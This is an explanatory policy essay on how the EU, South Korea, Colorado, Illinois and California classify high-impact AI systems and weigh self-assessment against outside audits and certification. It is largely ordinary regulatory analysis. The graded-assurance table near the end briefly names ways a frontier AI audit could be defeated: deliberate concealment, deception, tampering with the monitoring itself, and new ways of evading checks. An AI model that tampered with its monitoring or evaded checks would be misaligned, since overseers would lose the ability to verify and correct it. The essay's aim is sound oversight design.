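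Re-checking also requires a measurement that two competent people can repeat. Gujarat had legal limits and standard methods, so a large gap between two readings was evidence against the auditor. The AI Act sets no comparable limit for bias, so two honest assessors could disagree about the same hiring tool. New York's auditors use a fixed formula, so the city could give a random sample of their data to a second auditor and see whether the ratios match.

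## How to decide which AI systems are high-impact

A law on high-impact AI needs a test for which systems it covers. If a system falls outside the test, the company usually doesn't have to assess it or have an outside body do so. Lawmakers have used four criteria: what people use the system for, how severe the harm could be, how much the system influences a decision, and how large or capable the model is. Most laws combine at least two.

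### Four ways of drawing the line

The EU relies mainly on a list of uses. A list is easy to apply, because a bank can simply check whether the AI Act includes credit scoring, which it does. The list covers a use whatever the size of the company, but it misses harmful uses that nobody thought to include. Where it draws the line can also seem arbitrary. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, limit the entry on credit to essential services. These include mortgages and ordinary consumer credit, but not travel loans or premium credit cards. A tool that its provider offers only for travel loans is therefore not high-risk, but the same model is high-risk if the provider also offers it for mortgages. Software that only values the house behind a mortgage is not high-risk either, although a low valuation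 can lead the bank to reject the application.

A severity test considers how badly a system could hurt people and how likely that is. South Korea applies one within its listed areas, and Australia once proposed one without a list. Such a test can cover a harmful use that nobody foresaw, but someone has to estimate the harm, and the result depends on what they compare it with. According to the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee's summary of the South Korean drafts, *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), a company considers which right is at stake and how much the AI adds to the existing risk. Suppose a bank's old method wrongly rejected 1,200 of 20,000 creditworthy applicants a year, and a new AI tool wrongly rejects 1,000. The bank can argue that the tool lowers the risk, although it still denies loans to 1,000 creditworthy people a year.

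The same firm's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) adds that the assessment should consider positive effects and social acceptability, so a company can count the benefits it expects in its own favour. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, objects that some harms from AI are too uncertain to calculate. For example, a lender that starts to score people by how they use their phones has no record from which to estimate its errors.

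Colorado combines a list of areas with a test of whether the system influences the decision. The test leaves out trivial uses, such as software that sorts applications by date, and focuses on systems that help decide matters such as who gets a loan. The test can miss influence that people don't notice. A clerk who sees a low score before opening a file may read the file more harshly and still believe the score made no difference. The test also depends on how the deployer uses the system, which the provider often cannot see.

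A threshold based on scale suits general-purpose models, which have no single use to list. South Korea's rules for frontier models apply to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This total can be measured in more than one way, though a number looks more objective than a word such as "significant". Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* notes that the guidelines describe theoretical, statistical and hardware-based methods.

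The threshold misses any dangerous model trained with less computation, and nearly every system built to make decisions about individuals. For example, a simple scoring model with 100 inputs might be trained by going over a million past loans 100 times. At four operations per input, that takes 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations. The threshold is more than two million billion times higher.

### One loan-scoring tool under three laws

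Suppose a bank buys a machine-learning tool that scores applications for home-repair loans from 0 to 100. A clerk reads each application along with its score and then decides. The tool is far too small for a threshold based on scale, but the other tests give different answers in the EU, South Korea and Colorado. Each row after the first changes one fact:

| Situation | EU | South Korea | Colorado's 2026 act |
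|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk reviews each case properly | High-risk | Probably not high-impact | Covered, unless the score made no difference |
| The clerk approves whatever the score suggests | High-risk | Probably high-impact | Covered |
| The bank built the tool for itself | High-risk | Probably not high-impact, and the Act may not apply to the bank | Covered |
| The tool sets insurance prices | High-risk for life and health, but not for car or home | Unclear | Covered |
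| A general-purpose assistant does the scoring | High-risk, though it may be the bank or the assistant's maker that is responsible | Probably not high-impact | Covered, though often only the bank has duties |

In the EU, a system that scores applicants for a listed high-risk use remains high-risk even if a person is involved in the decision. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so it cannot remove a use from the list. Human involvement can only help to show that a system qualifies for an exemption, for example because it does preparatory work. Scoring goes beyond preparation because it is a specific evaluation of the applicant. It is also profiling, which rules out an exemption. South Korea's guidelines, by contrast, generally don't count a tool as high-impact if its output gets a genuine human review. The Colorado General Assembly named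 scoring as an example of material influence on a decision.

Complying with the rules for high-impact AI systems costs a company much more in the EU than in Colorado, where a lender may be able to meet its notice duties with the letter that federal credit law already requires it to send.

If the clerk approves the score without checking it, only South Korea's classification of the tool changes. The tool was already high-risk in the EU, and the bank would also have trouble meeting the Act's human oversight requirement. In Colorado, the clerk's approval would not count as a meaningful review if a rejected applicant asked for one.

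A bank that builds the tool for its own use is both provider and deployer in the EU, so it has to do the conformity assessment. Colorado doesn't treat a company as a developer if it builds a tool for internal purposes and doesn't offer it to others, but the bank still has all of a deployer's duties to applicants. In South Korea, the bank could argue that it provides loans, not AI. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, another law firm's guide, mentions an exclusion for internal use for "reference purposes", so the bank might also call the score a reference for the clerk, though that argument would be weak if low scores nearly always led to refusals.

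Whether an AI system used in insurance is high-impact depends heavily on the wording of each list. The EU's list covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not car or home insurance. Cover that pays off a loan if the borrower dies counts as life insurance, so a bank's software could be high-risk when it prices that cover but not when it prices insurance on the borrower's house. Colorado's list includes insurance pricing without limiting it to certain kinds of insurance, but customers can demand an explanation and a review only if their price is high enough to restrict their access to cover. South Korea's list doesn't mention insurance, so it is unclear whether these systems count there.

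General-purpose assistants are the hardest systems to classify. Suppose a bank clerk pastes credit applications into a chatbot and asks for a score. Under the European Commission's draft, whether the chatbot is high-risk depends on how its maker presents it. It counts as high-risk if the maker markets it for almost any purpose and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. If the maker has clearly excluded credit scoring, a bank that uses the chatbot for it changes the intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties, including a conformity assessment of software that the bank didn't build and cannot inspect.

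Colorado divides responsibility more simply. The bank is a deployer whatever software it uses, and the chatbot's maker must give the bank documentation only if the maker sold, marketed or configured the chatbot for such decisions. South Korea applies the same two-step test to the chatbot as to the purchased tool, so the result again depends on the clerk.

A bank could replace machine learning with a points formula that its staff wrote by hand. The formula would fall outside the EU's law, which covers only systems that infer how to produce their output. Colorado's act can still apply, because it isn't limited to AI.

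### Whether human reviewers catch errors

South Korea's lenient treatment of the careful clerk makes sense only if careful clerks catch the tool's mistakes. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) tested this for the European Commission's research centre. In the study, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

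In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates, with or without simulated AI recommendations. People who had no AI advice, or unbiased advice, selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases.

Human reviewers can catch some of an AI system's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania who used a risk score to decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when overruling a score required a supervisor's approval. They also had the details of each call, which probably helped them notice when a score did not fit.

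*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people alone did better than the AI alone. A loan clerk is therefore likely to add most when the clerk has information the tool lacks, for example that an applicant's income fell because of parental leave. A clerk who sees only the score and the data behind it has little basis for correcting the score.

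These studies don't justify an exemption for every tool with a human reviewer, even a conscientious one. A better rule would require evidence that the reviewer catches errors. A bank could slip 50 applications with deliberately wrong scores into the clerk's normal work and count how many the clerk corrects. The review would be a useful safeguard if the clerk corrected 45 of them, but not if the clerk corrected only 5. The share of ordinary scores that the clerk overrules is less informative, because a clerk with an excellent tool would rarely need to overrule it. Colorado's definition of meaningful review describes the reviewer's training and conduct, but doesn't require anyone to measure the results.

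The evidence also raises a difficulty for the EU, because the Act relies on human oversight as one of the main safeguards for high-risk systems. The Commission's draft rightly stops providers from avoiding the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer, but systems within that class still depend on such oversight.

### When a company classifies its own system

In all three places, the company makes the first decision about whether the law covers its system, and it has a financial reason to decide that the law does not. Suppose high-risk status would cost a provider €50,000 for one system, and an authority would fine it €500,000 for wrongly avoiding that status. A provider that cares only about money gains by avoiding it whenever the chance of detection is below 10 per cent, because the expected fine is then less than €50,000. If compulsory certification raises the cost to €100,000, the break-even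 chance rises to 20 per cent. A stricter regime therefore needs more detection or larger fines to keep companies as honest as before.

Companies that decide for themselves which of their AI systems are high-impact may be tempted to include too few. Many New York employers, for example, decided that the audit law did not apply to them. But companies also care about their reputations, and a cautious legal department may class too many systems as high-impact.

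A company can usually get the classification it wants without lying. In the EU, a tool whose main purpose is detecting fraud falls outside the high-risk entry on credit, even if a bank also uses its output to judge creditworthiness. A vendor therefore has a reason to describe a scoring model as a fraud detector. To close some of these gaps, the European Commission would treat components that work together as one system, so a vendor could not split a scoring tool into harmless-looking parts and exempt each one. It also wants providers to interpret the exemptions narrowly.

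The least burdensome remedy is to make the company write down its reasons. An EU provider that exempts a listed system has to describe the system's purpose, why it is on the list, which exemption applies, and why it does not profile people. This makes a careless company consider whether the exemption applies, and if a company lies, an authority can use the false document against it. The requirement achieves much less if no authority ever asks for the document.

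A public register lets outsiders see who has claimed an exemption. The Commission's draft guidelines encourage deployers to consult the EU's register, so a bank could ask a vendor why it considers its tool preparatory. Providers have to register a listed system that qualifies for an exemption, but not a system they think was never on the list. This leaves a large gap, since the vendor with the "fraud detector" would not appear in the register.

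Advance rulings help honest companies that are unsure whether their systems are high-impact. South Korea's ministry gives them on request, and Baker Botts reports that the ministry can consult an expert committee. In the EU, companies can ask a service desk or a national authority. However, a ruling depends on the applicant's own description of its product, and a company that expects an unwelcome answer can choose not to apply.

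Spot checks can reach companies that stay silent. For loan scoring, EU authorities already know who the banks are. An authority could choose 10 per cent of banks at random each year, ask what software they use on applicants, and read the reasons for leaving any tool out of the high-risk class. If inspectors recognised bad reasons, these checks would be about enough to remove the gain in the €50,000 example. Random re-checks were also part of the reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful. Spot checks need staff, but written reasons make each check much quicker, so the two remedies work best together.

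### A fixed list or an open standard

The main argument for a fixed list is that it is predictable. A provider can check whether its product is on the list before spending money on development, and two providers with the same product should get the same answer. An open standard, such as South Korea's "significant" effect, becomes clearer as regulators and courts decide cases. That process has barely begun in South Korea because the ministry is deferring most investigations.

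The argument for an open standard is that lawmakers cannot foresee every harmful use, and companies can design products to fall just outside a list. A list might include lending but omit car insurance, even though a driver who needs a car to get to work may suffer more from an unfair premium than from an unfair refusal of a small loan. A standard based on the severity of harm could cover both without a change in the law.

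The European Commission has to review the EU's list every year, and can add uses or change the exemptions without a new law. But new uses have to belong to one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as those already listed, so adding a use outside those areas would need a new law.

Fry argues that any classification of risk involves judgements about whose interests matter most, and that these judgements tend to neglect marginalised groups. The Commission's view that travel loans are not essential might look wrong to someone who has to borrow to fly to a parent's funeral. This criticism applies to both approaches, but a list at least makes these judgements public, so people can dispute them. The Commission published its draft to collect objections. Under an open standard, each company makes these judgements privately about its own product.

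While companies classify their own systems, a list is better for familiar uses such as lending and hiring, because vague wording gives the most freedom to the companies with the most to gain from it. An open standard is safer when a regulator applies it. The regulator could be allowed to designate an unlisted system as high-impact after evidence of serious harm, and give the company several months to comply. It could then deal with an unfair car insurance tool without making every other company guess whether its own system's effects are "significant".

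## When certification is worth its cost

Classifying an AI system as high-impact does not determine who should check it. Outside certification costs money and takes time, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough additional harm compared with the company's own check.

### A simple test

Certification is worth its cost if:

*p* × (*c* − *s*) × *H* > fee + cost of delay

Here *p* is the chance that a system has a serious defect. Certification catches a share *c* of such defects before release, while the company's own checks alone catch a share *s*. *H* is the harm a defect does if it isn't caught. The left side is therefore the average harm that certification prevents.

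Suppose a hiring tool has a 5 per cent chance of a serious defect, a certifier would catch 70 per cent of such defects, and the company would catch 40 per cent. These figures and those in the table are invented:

| Situation | Harm prevented on average | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defect does €2 million of harm, and the fee is €20,000 | 5% × 30% × €2m = €30,000 | €20,000 | Yes |
| The launch also slips, which costs €15,000 | €30,000 | €35,000 | No |
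| The launch slips, but a defect does €10 million of harm | 5% × 30% × €10m = €150,000 | €35,000 | Yes |

The gap between *c* and *s* matters more than the certifier's skill. If the company already caught 65 per cent of defects, the same certifier would prevent only €5,000 of harm. The company and the certifier might also find different defects. If their chances of catching a defect were independent, they would catch 82 per cent between them, and certification would prevent €42,000 of harm, enough to justify the delay.

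For frontier models, the possible harm is so large that even a small chance of a defect can justify an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 for the lightest audit it recommends. If a defect would do $1 billion of damage and an audit made catching it 30 percentage points more likely, a $600,000 audit would pay for itself once the chance of such a defect exceeded 0.2 per cent. If the audit made catching it only 3 points more likely, the chance of a defect would have to exceed 2 per cent, and nobody knows which of these two improvements is closer to what an audit would achieve.

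### What the formula leaves out

A company may take more care if it knows an outsider will check its system. If this extra care reduced the chance of a defect in the hiring tool from 5 to 4 per cent, certification would prevent €36,000 of harm instead of €30,000, just enough to cover the fee and the delay.

The formula includes all the harm, including harm to rejected applicants, who are not party to the sale. A company deciding whether to buy a certificate considers only what it expects to lose from lawsuits and departing customers. If that is €400,000 of the €2 million, the certificate saves the company only €6,000, so the company will not pay a €20,000 fee, even though the public would gain. This is the main economic argument for making certification compulsory.

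A certificate can also encourage employers to adopt a good tool they would otherwise distrust, but it may make them less watchful. Without certification, the expected harm from the hiring tool is €60,000 (5% × 60% × €2 million). With it, the expected harm should fall to €30,000. If reassured employers took longer to catch the remaining defects and the damage doubled as a result, the expected harm would return to €60,000, and certification would no longer reduce it.

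Certifiers may reject sound systems, and delay can cause harm as well as cost money. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a US government report, cites a comment that licensing could slow even the correction of errors in products already on sale.

The formula is useful for showing what someone would have to measure, but reliable values of *c* and *s* for AI barely exist.

### Whether companies hide faults and outsiders find them

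The case for compulsory certification depends on five premises:

1. Companies under-report their faults.
2. Outsiders can find them.
3. Agreed standards exist.
4. There are enough assessors.
5. A certificate stays true after the system changes.

There is plenty of evidence from other industries that companies under-report faults. PIP hid its use of industrial silicone in breast implants, and two Boeing pilots deceived the regulator about flight-control software. AI companies can point to times they reported against their own interests, as OpenAI did when it shelved a model that had failed its tests, but such cases don't show how many faults companies keep quiet about. A law also has to work for the least candid companies. Companies can under-report without lying, too. For example, the maker of a hiring tool can choose the measure of fairness on which the tool does best.

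It is less certain that outsiders can find what companies miss. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an audit can give a misleading picture of a company even when its findings are accurate for what was examined. An auditor may test the public version of a model while staff use a riskier one internally. The company may loosen a filter after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. The company may also protect its public service well but guard its model weights poorly.

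Giving auditors more access reduces these problems. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which will require audits of the largest frontier developers, entitles auditors to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may still make auditors read documents on its premises or forbid them to take notes.

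A hiring tool is easier to audit than a frontier model. With good records of applicants and results, an auditor can compare how the tool treats men and women without understanding the model's inner workings. Outside checks are therefore more dependable for hiring tools, though a missed fault in a frontier model could do far more damage.

### Whether there are standards and assessors

When California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that national and international standards were still developing. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports the association's concern that the state would add a separate regime. The association is right about the standards. Brundage and colleagues, who want more audits, also found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI.

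Supporters of compulsory checks answer that expert assessors can develop the tests. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* concedes that "the tests don't exist yet" and treats this as a reason to license private verifiers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards written into law, because methods will change.

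Verifiers can probably revise a test faster than a legislature can. But if each verifier writes its own test, companies have a reason to hire the one with the easiest test, so a regulator still needs some common standard for comparing their methods. Illinois avoids much of this difficulty by having auditors check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The framework gives auditors something definite to check, but it was written by the developer they are auditing.

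Assessors are also scarce. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), a column by two founders of an AI assurance company, argues that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". Accounting firms know how to audit a company against written rules but have little expertise in frontier models. Specialist laboratories have that expertise but mostly test models and do not certify compliance. The column adds that many laboratories have research ties to AI companies. It says the law forbids such ties, but the law bans financial interests between auditor and developer, which a research tie need not involve.

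The columnists would gain from a larger assurance industry, but Brundage and colleagues also describe a small field, estimating that specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations. METR has roughly 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has about 15 to 20. This may be enough staff for light audits of a few very large developers, but it is not enough for deep, continuous audits of them all.

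Certifying ordinary high-impact systems would take more assessors, but not an unreasonable number. Tests in Singapore's pilot typically took 50 to 100 hours. At that rate, testing 10,000 systems a year would occupy about 300 to 600 people full time, not counting time spent reading documents or making return visits.

A law can create demand for these people, and the columnists point out that American securities laws of the 1930s helped build the auditing profession. But in their account, someone finds a way to measure the thing in question before such a profession develops. The lack of standards is therefore a more serious problem than the lack of staff. Illinois has allowed about eighteen months between signing its law and the first compulsory audits, in January 2028. The EU's experience with medical devices suggests that a deadline alone may not produce enough assessors.

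### Whether a certificate survives an update

A certificate describes the system that the assessor examined, but AI systems keep changing. Under EU law, a system that undergoes a "substantial modification" is treated as a new system and needs a new assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) examines this concept. A change after release is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the AI Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

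Ferrario illustrates the difficulty with a hospital that uses AI to sort emergency patients into high or low priority. An outbreak of a respiratory disease hits older patients hardest, so the incoming patients no longer resemble those in the training data. The provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds rules to reduce differences between age groups, and introduces a new kind of explanation for each decision. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider does not directly oversee. Accuracy stays stable, but the explanations become useless to doctors talking to patients' families. The provider, which has sold licences to twelve institutions, insists it is the same system, but many doctors think it is a different one that needs a full reassessment.

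Ferrario argues that a system stays the same only if it keeps its function, its commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and its overall level of trustworthiness. The new fairness rules and explanations would therefore make the hospital's system a new one, unless the provider had planned for them. The exception for planned changes is sensible, because a company should be able to make routine updates that an assessor has already considered. But it also rewards a provider for writing a very broad plan. Ferrario warns that companies may exploit vague rules to avoid a costly reassessment, and says it is unrealistic to expect anyone to foresee every change.

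Ferrario proposes combining measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into a few overall levels, and considering a reassessment when a system drops from one level to another. Small fluctuations would then not trigger a review. But an improvement in one measure can hide a decline in another. If a hiring tool's accuracy score rises from 80 to 90 while its fairness score falls from 80 to 70, the average is still 80. Setting a minimum score for each measure would prevent this.

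Brundage and colleagues suggest "live certification", in which a certificate would specify the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the system. An important change would suspend or downgrade the certificate until a review. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger this. The threshold greatly affects cost. If a company updated its hiring tool every week and each update triggered a €20,000 review, it would pay more than €1 million a year to prevent €30,000 of expected harm.

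Ferrario describes two airport identification systems that use the same models but run at different speeds, and finds no test in the AI Act for whether they count as one system. If they do, the vendor could use evidence about one for both. Otherwise, it may have to pay for much of the same work twice.

The premise is false as stated, because no certificate stays accurate without further work. The fee in the cost test should therefore cover monitoring and later reviews as well as the first visit, but this is no reason to abandon certification.

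### Who pays, and whether large firms gain

The company usually pays the certifier and may pass the cost on to its customers. Applicants benefit from a fairer hiring tool without paying for the check, but the delay it causes hurts employers who wanted the tool sooner.

A fixed certification fee is hardest on small sellers. Suppose each employer that uses the hiring tool adds €20,000 to the harm a defect would do. For a seller with 100 customers, the possible harm is then €2 million, as in the first example, and certification prevents €30,000 of it on average. For a start-up with 10 customers, it prevents only €3,000, far less than the €20,000 fee. Requiring a certificate for every hiring tool could therefore be worthwhile overall but a bad bargain for the smallest sellers. The number of customers is not always a good guide to the possible harm, though, because a faulty medical system can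 kill people even if only one hospital uses it.

Many companies could afford the €3,000 to €7,500 that the EU originally estimated for an outside check. A frontier audit fee of $300,000 to $600,000 is about 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but 15 to 30 per cent for one that earns $2 million. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might not launch a product if they had to undergo even a light audit.

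The start-up group Engine told NTIA that compulsory certification could create a "regulatory moat" around established companies. NTIA concluded that certifying all AI systems would be impractical and that governments should weigh any requirement against the need to let new companies enter the market.

Some people are suspicious when large companies support regulation. OpenAI told NTIA that it favoured licensing for the most capable future models. In 2026 it supported both California laws, and the CBS News report *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes its support for a federal bill. Anthropic and OpenAI also backed the Illinois law. These companies may hope to burden their rivals, but they may also want one set of rules or think the risks are real.

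The Illinois law is a poor example of a rule that protects large companies from smaller competitors, because its audit requirement exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law also makes large developers share the state's administrative costs. Small companies are more likely to suffer if big customers start to demand certificates from every supplier, including those the law exempts.

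### Designs between self-assessment and certification

Governments do not have to choose between trusting every company and certifying every system. In late 2026, most of the alternatives were still proposals or laws whose main provisions had yet to begin:

| Design | Status for AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Self-assessment with random inspections | Proposal |
| Compulsory audits for the largest developers | Law in Illinois, with audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress |
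| Assessors whom the regulator chooses or pays | Mostly a proposal |
| State-approved verification bodies | Law in California, with criteria due by January 2028 |
| Legal protection for certified companies | Proposal, which California dropped |
| Graded assurance for frontier audits | Proposal, with trials of the lowest level |

**Random inspections** avoid delaying every launch. In the invented example, inspecting one hiring tool in ten would cost an average of €2,000 per tool. If inspectors arrived when half the harm had already happened, they would prevent €1,500 of harm per tool. But if the risk of inspection reduced the chance of a defect from 5 to 4.5 per cent, that would prevent another €6,000 per tool. Most of the benefit would come from making companies more careful, so the regulator would need penalties large enough to worry them. EU authorities will be able to inspect high-risk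 systems when the AI Act's duties begin, but that power does not commit them to choosing systems at random.

**Auditing only the top tier** concentrates scarce assessors on the companies whose models could do the most harm. The Illinois law covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it requires audits only of those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028, these larger developers must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report on whether they have substantially complied. The auditor cannot stop a release. A developer that fails to have the audit done can be fined up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a deeper audit would cost $1 million or more, so the first fine could be less than the price of the audit.

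A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors, a federal official would license and oversee verification bodies. King explains that these bodies would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework is adequate, whereas the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its framework. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* lists revenue thresholds of $50 million for a first tier of duties and $5 billion for very large developers. The Washington Examiner piece adds that a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model's release if a verifier found it too dangerous.

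The bill would also have Congress's auditors monitor for a shortage of assessors. It would create a single national standard, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, its other main sponsor, so it could displace the Illinois requirements. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before a House committee.

**Letting the regulator choose or pay the assessor** removes much of the reason to please the company. Gujarat's pollution audits became far more truthful after a reform that included both changes, but few AI laws have followed. Illinois and California let the company pay its auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, so the auditor may still want to please the company to win next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a levy on the industry or a fund run by a regulator could pay instead, but say there is too little evidence to recommend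 any of these yet. The EU's rules come closest to Gujarat's reform, because a public authority will assess biometric systems used by police, immigration or asylum services if those systems need an outside check.

Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes an early plan for **licensed verification bodies** from the campaign group Fathom. Companies that volunteered for certification would receive some protection from liability. An early version of California's SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

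Legal protection gives companies a strong reason to join a certification scheme, but no reason to choose a strict certifier. If a company has a 10 per cent chance of losing a €1 million lawsuit, certification that halves that chance is worth €50,000 to it, even if the certifier finds no faults. The people it injures would find it harder to prove their case.

California removed the presumption before passing the law. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit. No company has to hire a verification body. By January 2028, the state must set criteria for approving these bodies, and applicants will have to disclose their proposed methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls,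 processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 also sets standards for auditors' independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California is therefore building a supply of assessors before requiring most companies to use them.

Other states are less far along. Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom. Virginia ordered a study of the idea, due in November 2026, and Minnesota legislators have introduced a bill to license verification bodies.

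**Graded assurance** would tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels:

| Level | Length and access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing one system from outside | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
| 2: moderate | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud and problems in areas the auditor did not sample |
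| 3: high | Several years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks, including of computer hardware, by several teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought that level 2 could be ready by mid-year with enough investment, but that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

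The labels would help prevent false reassurance. Without them, two companies could both claim a clean audit even if one had let outsiders test a single model for three weeks and the other had opened its records for months. But the labels would not show whether a company is safe, because an auditor could conclude with high confidence that its safeguards are poor. A reader would need to see the finding as well as the level. Illinois does not require auditors to state a level, though they must describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed.
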